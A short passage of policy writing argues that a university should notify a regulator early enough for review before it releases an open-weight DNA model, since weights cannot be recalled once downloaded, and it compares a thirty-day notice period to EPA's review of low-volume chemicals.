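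Reopening an exemption works best while the developer still controls the model. The regulator can order new tests or tell a company to switch off a service, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The university therefore has to send its notice early enough for the regulator to read it before the DNA model is published. Thirty days might be enough, since EPA has the same time to review a low-volume chemical, although it often misses that deadline.
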